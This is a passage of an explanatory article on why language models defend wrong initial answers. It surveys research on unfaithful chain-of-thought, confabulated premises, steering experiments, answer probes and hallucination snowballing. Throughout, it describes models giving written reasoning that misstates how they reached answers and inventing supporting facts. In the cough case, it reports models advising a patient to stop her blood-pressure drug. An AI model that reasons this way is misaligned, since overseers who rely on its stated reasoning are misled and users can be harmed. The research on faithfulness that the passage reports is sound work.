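# When Language Models Defend a Wrong First Answer Instead of Revising It

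## What it means to defend a first answer

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many now write out some reasoning before they answer. This reasoning does not always catch mistakes. A model sometimes reaches a wrong conclusion early and then states facts, causes or rules that support it, even though the question contains the evidence needed to correct it. Researchers have studied this behaviour under several names, including post hoc reasoning, rationalisation, anchoring and unfaithful explanation. These terms overlap but differ in meaning, and one medical case shows many of the differences.

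### The cough that came before the drug

In September 2025 Peter Farag, a physician who runs clinical trials, gave eight language models a short case. A woman with asthma and recent weight gain started coughing two months ago. She then went to her doctor for a regular check-up, forgot to mention the cough, learned that she had high blood pressure, and left with a prescription for enalapril. The prompt told the model to act as a lung specialist and ask questions until it could confidently identify the trigger of the cough. Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of blood-pressure drugs well known to cause a dry cough, but this patient was coughing before she had the prescription, so the drug cannot have triggered her cough.

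*The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) reports that all eight models named enalapril as the trigger for the patient's cough and none asked a question. Farag then asked for a timeline of events and for a "steelman", the strongest version of an argument, but some of the models still did not correct the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro continued to blame the drug even after writing that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose". Some models told the patient to stop taking enalapril, which could leave her blood pressure untreated and would not treat the cause of the cough.

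This was an informal test of a single vignette. Farag's own answer, "silent" reflux (stomach contents reaching the throat without the usual heartburn), is also debatable, because the vignette at most hints at it. The order of events alone is enough to rule out enalapril. When Farag repeated the prompt on thirteen models in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time, Grok 4.20 was right in some of its forty runs (generally the longer ones), and the other eleven were wrong every time. Newer models have come out since, so the case is more useful as an example of the behaviour than as a measure of how common it is.

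### A four-part test

A model defends a first answer, in the sense used here, only when four conditions are all met: (1) the answer is wrong; (2) evidence against it is available in the prompt, a later message or the model's own text; (3) the model adds a false or unsupported claim that favours the answer; and (4) the model keeps the answer. "First answer" means the conclusion a model holds before or early in its reasoning, whether the model has written it down or it can be detected only in the network's internal activity.

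In the cough case, a model could defend its first answer with a sentence like this invented one: "Her earlier cough was probably her asthma, and the dry cough that matters set in once she had started the enalapril." The vignette describes one cough. The sentence splits it in two, and the only reason to believe in the second is that enalapril could have caused it. The practical danger is that a reader who does not go back to the prompt will find nothing wrong with the explanation.

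If a model had written only that enalapril was the trigger, it would have been wrong without defending anything. From the transcripts, Farag attributes the failure partly to a mistaken inference that the enalapril came first, which is the kind of false claim that defending an answer requires. But a model might also state the wrong order because it misread the prompt at the start, before it had an answer to defend. A single transcript seldom shows which happened, and much of the research on this subject consists of attempts to tell the two apart.

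The Gemini 2.5 Pro transcript raises a different difficulty, because there the model had the order right. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) sort faulty reasoning by whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them. They call it "confabulation" when the conclusion follows but at least one premise is false. In their example, they altered a model's internal activity to favour a wrong answer to a sports question, and the model supported that answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. They call it "non-entailment" when the premises are true but don't support the conclusion. The Gemini transcript looks like non-entailment, because the model wrote that the cough preceded the first dose and then named the drug. Unless the model also explained the dates away, it disregarded evidence without inventing any,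 so the case falls outside the test.

The added claim can also be a single bad step at the end of good work. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave a model a wrong final answer and asked for the reasoning a student might have followed to reach it. In one case the model correctly derived 18, then arbitrarily changed the computation to produce 36. In another it correctly solved for 10, then subtracted something without explanation to get 4. The paper calls this "correct-then-fudge". Defending a wrong answer requires the same kind of unsupported step, but here the researchers supplied the wrong answer, so the model wasn't defending a first answer of its own.

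### What the written reasoning may leave out

A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes out the calculation of the third side (25 + 144 = 169, whose square root is 13), then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Farag's second round included two models with this kind of extended reasoning, Kimi K2.5 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 DeepThink, and both named the wrong trigger every time.

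*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the steps in a chain of thought don't necessarily produce the answer just because they come before it. A model trained on many examples of the 5-12-13 triangle may settle on the answer 30 before it writes anything about Pythagoras. The working that follows would then be post hoc reasoning, which is reasoning produced after something else has determined the answer, even though every line would be correct. Such cases are not unusual. On a set of easy grade-school science questions, the model tested in the paper scored 96% both with and without a chain of thought.

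Rationalisation, a narrower term, is post hoc reasoning that defends an answer against evidence instead of testing it. From here on, confabulation means stating a false or unsupported fact, mechanism or rule that makes the answer appear to follow. A model can rationalise without confabulating by emphasising true points that favour its answer and ignoring the rest. That explanation would be biased but would not meet the four-part test.

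Faithfulness is a separate matter. It is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues require that the steps make a difference to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on them, and that the account disclose every critical cause. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that this is not strictly necessary, since a chain of thought can accurately report bad reasoning. To show how the requirements can fail, they imagine inserting a false line into the triangle question, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning where the number came from, the written steps are no longer the reason for the answer.

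A model can also give an unfaithful account of how it reached a right answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path inside the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. That method is valid, but it isn't how the model did the addition.

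Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, tried to count how often correctness and faithfulness part company. Two experts read chains of thought from four models on logic, mathematics, factual and biomedical questions and labelled each one:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for nearly a quarter of the correct answers and faithful for almost half of the wrong ones. These figures deserve some caution because the experts could not observe the model's internal reasoning. They had to rely on visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanation, and some of their labels are debatable. One question asked what "coma" originally stood for. The model traced the word to a Greek term for deep sleep and concluded, correctly, that it had never stood for anything. The experts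 marked this as an unexplained reversal, but a Greek origin is a good reason to think that the word is not an abbreviation. Another question asked for an ethnic group whose people love dancing. The model chose the Irish and rejected the correct option, that there is no group in which everyone loves dancing, saying that it contradicted the question's premise. The annotation reads "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", and a firmer judgment would be hard to support from the text alone.

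Shen and colleagues also treat post hoc reasoning as unfaithful by definition. Lanham and colleagues do not, and their convention is more useful. A chain of thought that opened with "the answer is 30, and here is a check" would be post hoc, but it would accurately describe what the model was doing. Merging the two ideas makes any evidence that an answer came early count as evidence that the explanation is false, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own support.

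### Anchoring, yielding and the question of motive

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of anchoring to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1974 described how seeing an arbitrary starting value shifts people's later estimates towards it. A label or finding met early on can also act as an anchor if it influences a judgement more than it should as evidence. Anchoring does not require a false explanation. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) put numerical anchors into prompts for six open models and measured how the probabilities of the candidate answers changed. The probabilities mostly shifted towards the anchor, though the size of the shift varied considerably between models. This shift can be measured before a model writes any justification.

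Farag lists anchoring among the causes of the cough error, but this is only partly convincing. The prescription is the last event in the vignette, so the models can hardly have anchored on it as early information. A more likely cause, which Farag also names, is the association between ACE inhibitors and dry cough. This association is common in medical writing, and the models would have learned it in training. Anchoring in the stricter sense could have begun once enalapril was in the conversation as the model's own answer.

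Defending an answer means keeping it despite evidence against it, but models also fail in the opposite direction, by giving up an answer when a user disagrees without offering evidence. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis while adding no clinical information, and nine models adopted the patient's belief in 23.2% of conversations on average. The two failures can produce similar text. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard mathematical problem with an incorrect hint, the model sometimes worked backwards and made up intermediate steps that led to the hinted result. Those steps look like a rationalisation, but the answer they support came from the user.

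To say that a model defends an answer is to describe a pattern in its output: a wrong conclusion, available counter-evidence, a new claim that supports the conclusion, and no revision. This vocabulary does not imply a motive such as pride, stubbornness or an intention to mislead. A model's own account cannot establish a motive either, and an admission of bias is no better evidence than a denial. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write? (2026)* gave six models the correct answer after they had tried to identify a teenager's writing, then asked them to explain their judgements. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes far more often than the others, in 68 of 114 sessions, but in separate blind trials it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its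 judgement.

Researchers explain the pattern in three broad ways. The first view is that the network settles its answer before the reasoning starts and the chain of thought is fitted to it. In support of this, Cox and colleagues found that on most of their tasks they could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. The second view is that the text itself is the cause, because a model tends to continue it consistently, including its mistakes. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that models changed their answers less often when the earlier answer was visible than when it was hidden. The third view is that keeping a first answer is often sound, as when a model in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) has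 picked the right clinical answer and must either keep it or switch to a wrong one. On this view, most of the failures are ordinary errors of knowledge or reading.

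## The view that the answer is settled before the reasoning

On the first view, the model's answer is fixed before it writes its chain of thought, and if true statements do not support that answer, the model produces false ones that do. If this view is correct, changing or removing the reasoning should often leave the answer the same, and some trace of the answer should exist inside the network before the first word of reasoning. By 2023, researchers were testing the first of these predictions using only the text that models produced.

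### Evidence from the models' answers

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that something a model never mentions can determine its answer. As Barez and colleagues recount, they put multiple-choice examples in the prompt and reordered the options so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for new questions too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. When it led a model to a wrong option, the model wrote a detailed argument for that option. The explanations were incomplete, but the experiment doesn't show when the pattern took effect. The network may have settled on B at once, or the pattern may have influenced the reasoning a little at each step.

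Lanham and colleagues tested when a model settles on its answer by cutting its reasoning short. They took chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests, cut each one off after the first sentence, then the second, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the early answer matched the final one, the remaining sentences had made no difference. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. The first view can explain this, because a model that can already answer a question needs the reasoning less.

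A second experiment in the same paper fits the view less well. The researchers replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was on the list and slightly closer. If the network had settled on 7.2% in advance, it could easily have returned to that answer here.

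*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ordinary questions, without tampering with the prompt or the reasoning as both earlier studies did. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions about places, people, books and films, in the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", so that one answer was yes and the other no. They put each question to 15 models ten times, always in a separate conversation. They flagged a pair when a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

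Some of the flagged responses change their reasoning when the question is reversed. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the latitudes and correctly said no in 198 of 200 responses. When asked the reverse, it still said no in 126 of 200, often arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. In a few responses about whether one Californian postcode lay west of another, Gemini 1.5 Pro stated that the numbers rise from west to east. When the question was reversed, it stated that they rise from east to west, and each rule led it to answer yes. In comparing the lengths of two novels, it kept *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages but gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages or about 600, depending on which book the question named first.

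A lean towards yes or no, followed by whatever facts support it, would explain all of this. But Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may instead change what the model recalls, and the recalled facts may then produce the answer. When asked only for the release date of a little-known Tamil film, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave dates ranging from 1987 to 2013, so it had no stable fact to distort. Recall cannot explain the cases in which a model kept the same facts and changed only the argument, but these made up a median of 18% of flagged pairs across models. About half of the pairs involved changed facts alone. The experiment is good evidence that models invent support for an answer they lean towards, but each question had its own conversation, so it doesn't test whether models would keep that answer when shown the contradiction.

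### Reading the answer before the first word

Testing the second prediction requires looking inside the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the computation at each position can use only the text up to that point. The computation at the question mark therefore cannot depend on the reasoning that follows. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers. By layer 25, "Canberra" was the top-ranked word at the question mark, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

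Cox and colleagues ran this check systematically, using five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms (such as an iPhone at the Battle of Iwo Jima), drawing conclusions from clues about an order, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the network's activations at that final colon. An activation is a long list of numbers that represents the network's state at one layer and position. They then let the model reason and answer, and sorted 500 recordings per task by the answer it eventually gave.

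Their probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations, is the difference between two averages:

w = m(yes) − m(no)

Here m(yes) is the mean activation for questions that the model went on to answer with yes, and m(no) is the mean for the rest. A new activation x gets a score according to how closely it points in the direction of w:

score(x) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line is the product of their lengths as vectors. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two questions that led to yes gave (4, 3) and (6, 5), and two that led to no gave (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1), so w, the difference between them, is (4, 3), with length 5. A new activation of (3, 4), also of length 5, scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96.

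To measure how well such scores predict the answer, the researchers used the AUC, or area under the curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. If two questions that ended in yes score 0.96 and 0.60, and two that ended in no score 0.80 and 0.28, the yes case wins three of the four possible comparisons and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 500 new questions per task, Cox and colleagues obtained these values:

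| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social judgement | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

Outside logical deduction, all but one of the values exceed 0.9. Written reasoning also raised accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models probably work out more of the answer in writing on that task. The same pattern does not hold across models, though. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on that task (from 65.4% to 89.6% correct) and also had the most readable early answer, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least readable one. A low value may sometimes reflect only a small model's erratic answers.

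A high value also doesn't prove that the network has made a decision. When the researchers translated the probe direction back into vocabulary, they tended to find general concepts that predict the answer, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than the answer labels. A mention of an iPhone at Iwo Jima may simply activate a representation of impossibility. That representation would nearly determine the answer, but it need not be the decision itself, only something that contributes to it.

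### Pushing a model towards the other answer

An answer that can be read from a model's activations might still have no influence on what the model writes next. To test this, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations and watching whether the behaviour changes. At every step after the prompt, they replaced x with x + αw, where the size of α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets the direction. In the two-number example, a question with activation (4, −3) has a product with w of 7. Adding w once gives (8, 0) and raises the product to 32, a strong move towards yes. Adding (3, −4), which has the same length as w but is at right angles to it, gives (7, −7) and leaves the product at 7. The researchers used random pushes at right angles to w as a control, because any large disturbance might spoil a model's answers.

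For every model and task, pushing along w flipped more answers than the random pushes used as a control. The difference was greatest in the two largest models, where random pushes had little effect. In the smaller models, strong random pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, as guessing between two options would.

The claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player comes from this experiment. Without steering, the model stated a true premise and answered correctly. In a golf problem, a steered Qwen model correctly repeated that Mel finished above Ada and then wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel", which allowed it to put Ada first. In other responses, the conclusion did not follow from the stated reasoning, an error called non-entailment. For example, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall but concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was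 implausible.

Cox and colleagues argue that steering cannot merely have damaged the model, because confabulating a false premise that fits the conclusion takes some competence. They also argue that non-entailment suggests the answer can change without the written reasoning causing the change. The first argument is fair, although confabulation was not the usual result. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, the language model that acted as judge classed 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them. The second argument is weaker, as the researchers concede, because they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer and so may have pushed it directly towards the word "yes".

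The larger limitation is that steering caused the wrong answers, and the models had answered these questions correctly without it. The results show that steering a model towards a wrong answer can be enough to make it invent support for that answer, but they don't measure how often models do this after making their own mistakes.

The researchers also tested how easily text could change the early answer. They took correct responses and replaced the reasoning with either three dots or a lightly edited version that pointed to the opposite conclusion. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the dots changed at most 20% of answers, as one would expect if the answer already existed. The misleading reasoning changed 52% to 78% of answers on anachronisms, but only 10% to 38% on social judgements. The probe had been almost perfect on both tasks, so an early answer can be readable and still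 easy to change. This is a problem for the first view, because if a few altered words can change the early answer, its existence doesn't explain why a model would keep it despite contrary evidence.

The evidence from reasoning models is mixed. Cox and colleagues tested only one, GPT-OSS 20B. Their probe reached 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering flipped hardly more answers than the control did. They suggest that reasoning models do more of their deciding in the text, because training rewards text that leads to right answers. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with a different choice, whether a reasoning model should call an external tool. They could predict the decision with high confidence before the model responded, sometimes before it had written a word of reasoning. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples,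 depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision. Reasoning training evidently does not rule out early decisions, but the range is too wide to support a general claim about these models yet.

### When the first answer is strong

How strongly a model favours an early answer may partly explain whether that answer survives contrary text. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave multiple-choice questions to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and first recorded the probability of each option without any reasoning. They summarised these probabilities as an entropy between 0 and 1, where a low value means a strong initial preference. Four equally likely options give 1, while 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others gives about 0.12.

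The researchers then let the models reason. In their main case, Mistral 7B on common-sense questions, when the model strongly preferred one answer at the start, its reasoning tended to be shorter, focus on that answer, and give fewer reasons to reject the others. The reasoning also ended at the original answer more often, even when that answer was wrong. This helps to explain why reasoning did not improve Mistral's score on these questions (71.1% correct without it, 69.0% with it) but raised its score on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%.

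A further experiment separated writing the reasoning from using it by having Mistral read another model's reasoning. That reasoning supported a different option from Mistral's own and contained enough information to settle the question. Mistral adopted the other model's conclusion 83% of the time when its own preference was weak, but only 51% of the time when its preference was strong. These findings are correlations, and "confirmation bias" is a loaded name for some of them. Strong preferences are troubling when they are wrong, but a model may also have a strong preference because the question is easy, in which case a short argument for the obvious option is enough.

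Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied one such error that occurs without steering or a planted hint. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there too, so the answer is to drive. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses and driving in 10. Neither longer reasoning nor a user profile stating that the car was in the driveway helped much. In one response the model wrote "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe..." and moved on without settling where the car was. The reasoning given in these responses is often sound but overlooks the need to bring the car, so the error is closer to rationalisation than to confabulation.

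Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to look for Qwen3-8B's answer just before it committed to one. The second model output "walk" for 10 of 16 responses that went on to recommend walking, but also for 5 of 6 that went on to recommend driving. On unrelated text it did so only 17% of the time. Perhaps walking is the network's starting answer in both groups, and long reasoning occasionally changes it. But the evidence comes from 22 responses by one model to one question. The method is also fragile, since rewording the question to the second model changed its success on a basic check from 2 in 16 to 11 in 16.

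### When reasoning models commit

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to study when an answer becomes stable during the long chains of thought of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the activations up to a given point, interrupted the model and made it answer, and had a separate model judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests factual recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the separate model could identify an answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

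When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90% throughout. Asked about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model considered the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together. So a model can drop even a confident early answer when its reasoning reaches the relevant fact. Across MMLU-Redux responses, reconsideration, sudden realisation and backtracking were about half as frequent per step where the probe was confident from start to finish as in other responses, which suggests that they usually reflect real uncertainty.

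In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three other reasoning models after each sentence and recorded each model's confidence in the answer it gave at that point. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence, which the researchers call the commitment boundary. In Gemma 4 26B it often came after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and in GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models often tried out other answers and dropped them. After it, they frequently hedged or rechecked, but they hardly ever changed their answer.

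In a further test on competition mathematics, the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning. The model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because, in the second case, the model still had its unaltered earlier reasoning in context. The study also left out every problem that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, where the answer is most likely to be settled from the start.

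Results for models that choose actions are mixed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that the models changed their preferred action six times on average before settling, typically around the middle of the reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models that may act or abstain, a probe three-quarters of the way through the reasoning predicted the decision little better than was possible from the text alone, but by the end its AUC was 0.976. For difficult problems and many choices of action, the evidence therefore fits the claim that the answer is settled before the reasoning ends better than the stronger claim that it is settled before the reasoning begins. Settling before the end still matters for wrong answers, because a check written after the model has committed may look careful but have almost no chance of changing the result.

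Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a model about to write a candidate answer must represent that word internally, whether or not it will end up choosing it. A probe applied in the middle of reasoning may therefore detect the candidate the model is about to write rather than its eventual answer. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on logic puzzles just before it named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, built in the same way, identified the eventual answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The result did not carry over to Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, where the eventual answer was easier to identify than the upcoming candidate.

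This objection is weaker against the work of Cox and colleagues because they took their readings before the model had written anything, when the next word was unlikely to be an answer. Forced answering avoids the objection because it needs no probe, but Scalena and colleagues note that demanding an answer pushes the model to commit to one it might otherwise have reconsidered.

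## The view that models follow what is already in the text

A rival account is that the model follows what is already in the text, with no hidden decision involved. A model's own words become part of the text it continues, so once a wrong answer is in that text, supporting it becomes more likely than contradicting it. Models learn this pattern from human writing, in which people who state an answer usually go on to defend it. The account fits the television problem described earlier, in which a planted wrong figure changed the model's answer.

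### How one word can tilt the rest

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

P(response) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × ...

Here w₁ is the first word, w₂ the second, and the upright bar means "given". Every term also depends on the question. Suppose someone asks whether 9,677 is a prime number, which it is, and the model is close to undecided, with a 55% chance of starting with "No" and 45% of starting with "Yes". These invented figures show what might come next:

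| Continuation | After "Yes" | After "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Names a factor, such as 13 | 1% | 90% |
| States that there are no factors | 94% | 1% |
| Takes back the first word | 1% | 3% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% |

The overall chance of a false factor is 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.01, or about 50%. Now suppose the same model, asked only whether 13 divides 9,677, would correctly answer that it doesn't nine times in ten. After the word "No", the model will still probably claim that 13 is a factor.

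The two views differ on what would happen if someone replaced that first word with "Yes". If the network had already settled on "no", it should still have some tendency to return to that answer. If the written word is the cause, the explanation should change to support "yes".

### The origin of "snowballing"

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave this process its name. Snowballing means making further false claims because an earlier mistake is already in the text. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions in which a wrong answer would call for a specific false claim that is easy to check:

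- **Prime numbers.** Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The answer was always yes, so a model that said no would need to invent a factor.
- **Senators.** Did any US senator represent a certain state and attend a certain college? The answer was always no, so a model that said yes would need to name someone who did not fit.
- **Flights.** Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one city to another? The answer was always no, so a model that said yes would need a flight that was not on the list.

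ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) began its response with "Yes" or "No" 98.40% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 95.67% of the time. The researchers argue that a model can't do enough computation before giving that answer, because the amount it can do for each word is fixed and these problems need a sequence of steps. ChatGPT answered 39.87% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. Every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 said that 10,733 was not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, but that product is 10,731.

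The researchers then put each false claim to the same model in a new conversation, for example by asking whether 10,733 is divisible by 3. ChatGPT recognised 67.37% of its false claims as false and GPT-4 recognised 87.03%, so most of these claims did not come from simple ignorance. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the correct answer was nearly always no, and a model inclined to say no would have scored well without recognising any errors.

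The experiment also does not fully establish the cause. On either view, a model that answers in its first word has settled on the answer before it writes the explanation, and Zhang and colleagues did not swap the first word to see whether the explanation would change to match.

### What changed when models began to reason first

Asking for the reasoning before the answer prevented many of these errors. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", the models erred on none of the senator questions, at most 10% of the prime number questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, with the early mistake now in the reasoning instead of the answer. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when only two did, then used the nonexistent third flight in its route.

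Models trained to reason at length still make such mistakes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tested two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, one of them trained to reason, on 2,500 problems. A larger model located the faulty step in each wrong response and turned any factual error into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the responses with faulty reasoning, the small model had got a fact wrong that it could state correctly when asked about it separately. This resembles the result from 2023, but a correct second attempt does not prove that the earlier text caused the first error, because the model might have made a random slip or lost track of the fact in a long passage.

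Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one false claim follows another in long factual answers. The measure is a ratio:

relative risk = P(next claim false | this claim false) / P(next claim false | this claim true)

In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after another false claim as after a true one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Over the same range, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%, so the larger model was wrong about half the time after a false claim (29% × 1.71 ≈ 50%). The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is, because the larger models made fewer false claims overall.

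False claims could also cluster because some topics are harder than others. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by comparing claims within responses that contained both true and false ones. Chakrabarti then used a stronger model's word probabilities to adjust the original model's at risky points between one false claim and the next, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This suggests that the text between a mistake and the next false claim matters, although part of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge. The models also answered more consistently on later false claims than on the first one in a run. This fits the invented table, where choosing "No" is close to a guess but the false factor that follows is not.

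The best evidence that reasoning training helps comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which had models carry out long sequences of simple steps. Models without extended reasoning made more errors when their history contained errors, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every answer in their history was wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that the benefit varied by task. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models, but on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher (58.4% against 54.1%).

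### When the false claim comes from the user

If models follow what is in the text, a false statement in the question should have a similar effect. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2% to 11%, but reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. They also agreed more often when the request assumed the claim more strongly.

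The researchers then read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt during its reasoning. They report that models introduced small errors while assembling support in 82% of "these instances", and that later steps built on those errors. "These instances" could mean all 240 responses or only those with expressed doubt, which would be about 47% of the total with such errors. In 43% of cases the models selected or misrepresented evidence, and in around 12% they fabricated it.

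The models may have invented evidence to carry out the task they were given, even though their responses resemble snowballing. Nearly all the fabrication came in response to the two strongest kinds of request, in which the user asked for a piece of writing in support of the claim. The user also supplied the first answer, so the study is better evidence of how models build a case for a false claim than of why they keep their own conclusions.

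*MM-Snowball* (2026) extends the test to conversations about images. A question presupposes something that the image does not show, and later questions are about its causes or how it compares with other things. The models tended to stay consistent with the false premise in the earlier conversation rather than with the image, even though the image was available throughout as evidence for a correction.

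### Whether anchoring is the same process

Snowballing begins with a claim that later text can support or contradict, but a number can shift an estimate even when it isn't part of a claim about the answer. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, compared two ways of introducing a number. In the first, they asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then asked how many it has. In the second, they wrote "The slot machine stopped on 114" before asking what a pelican weighs.

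For the first kind of question they used an index from psychology:

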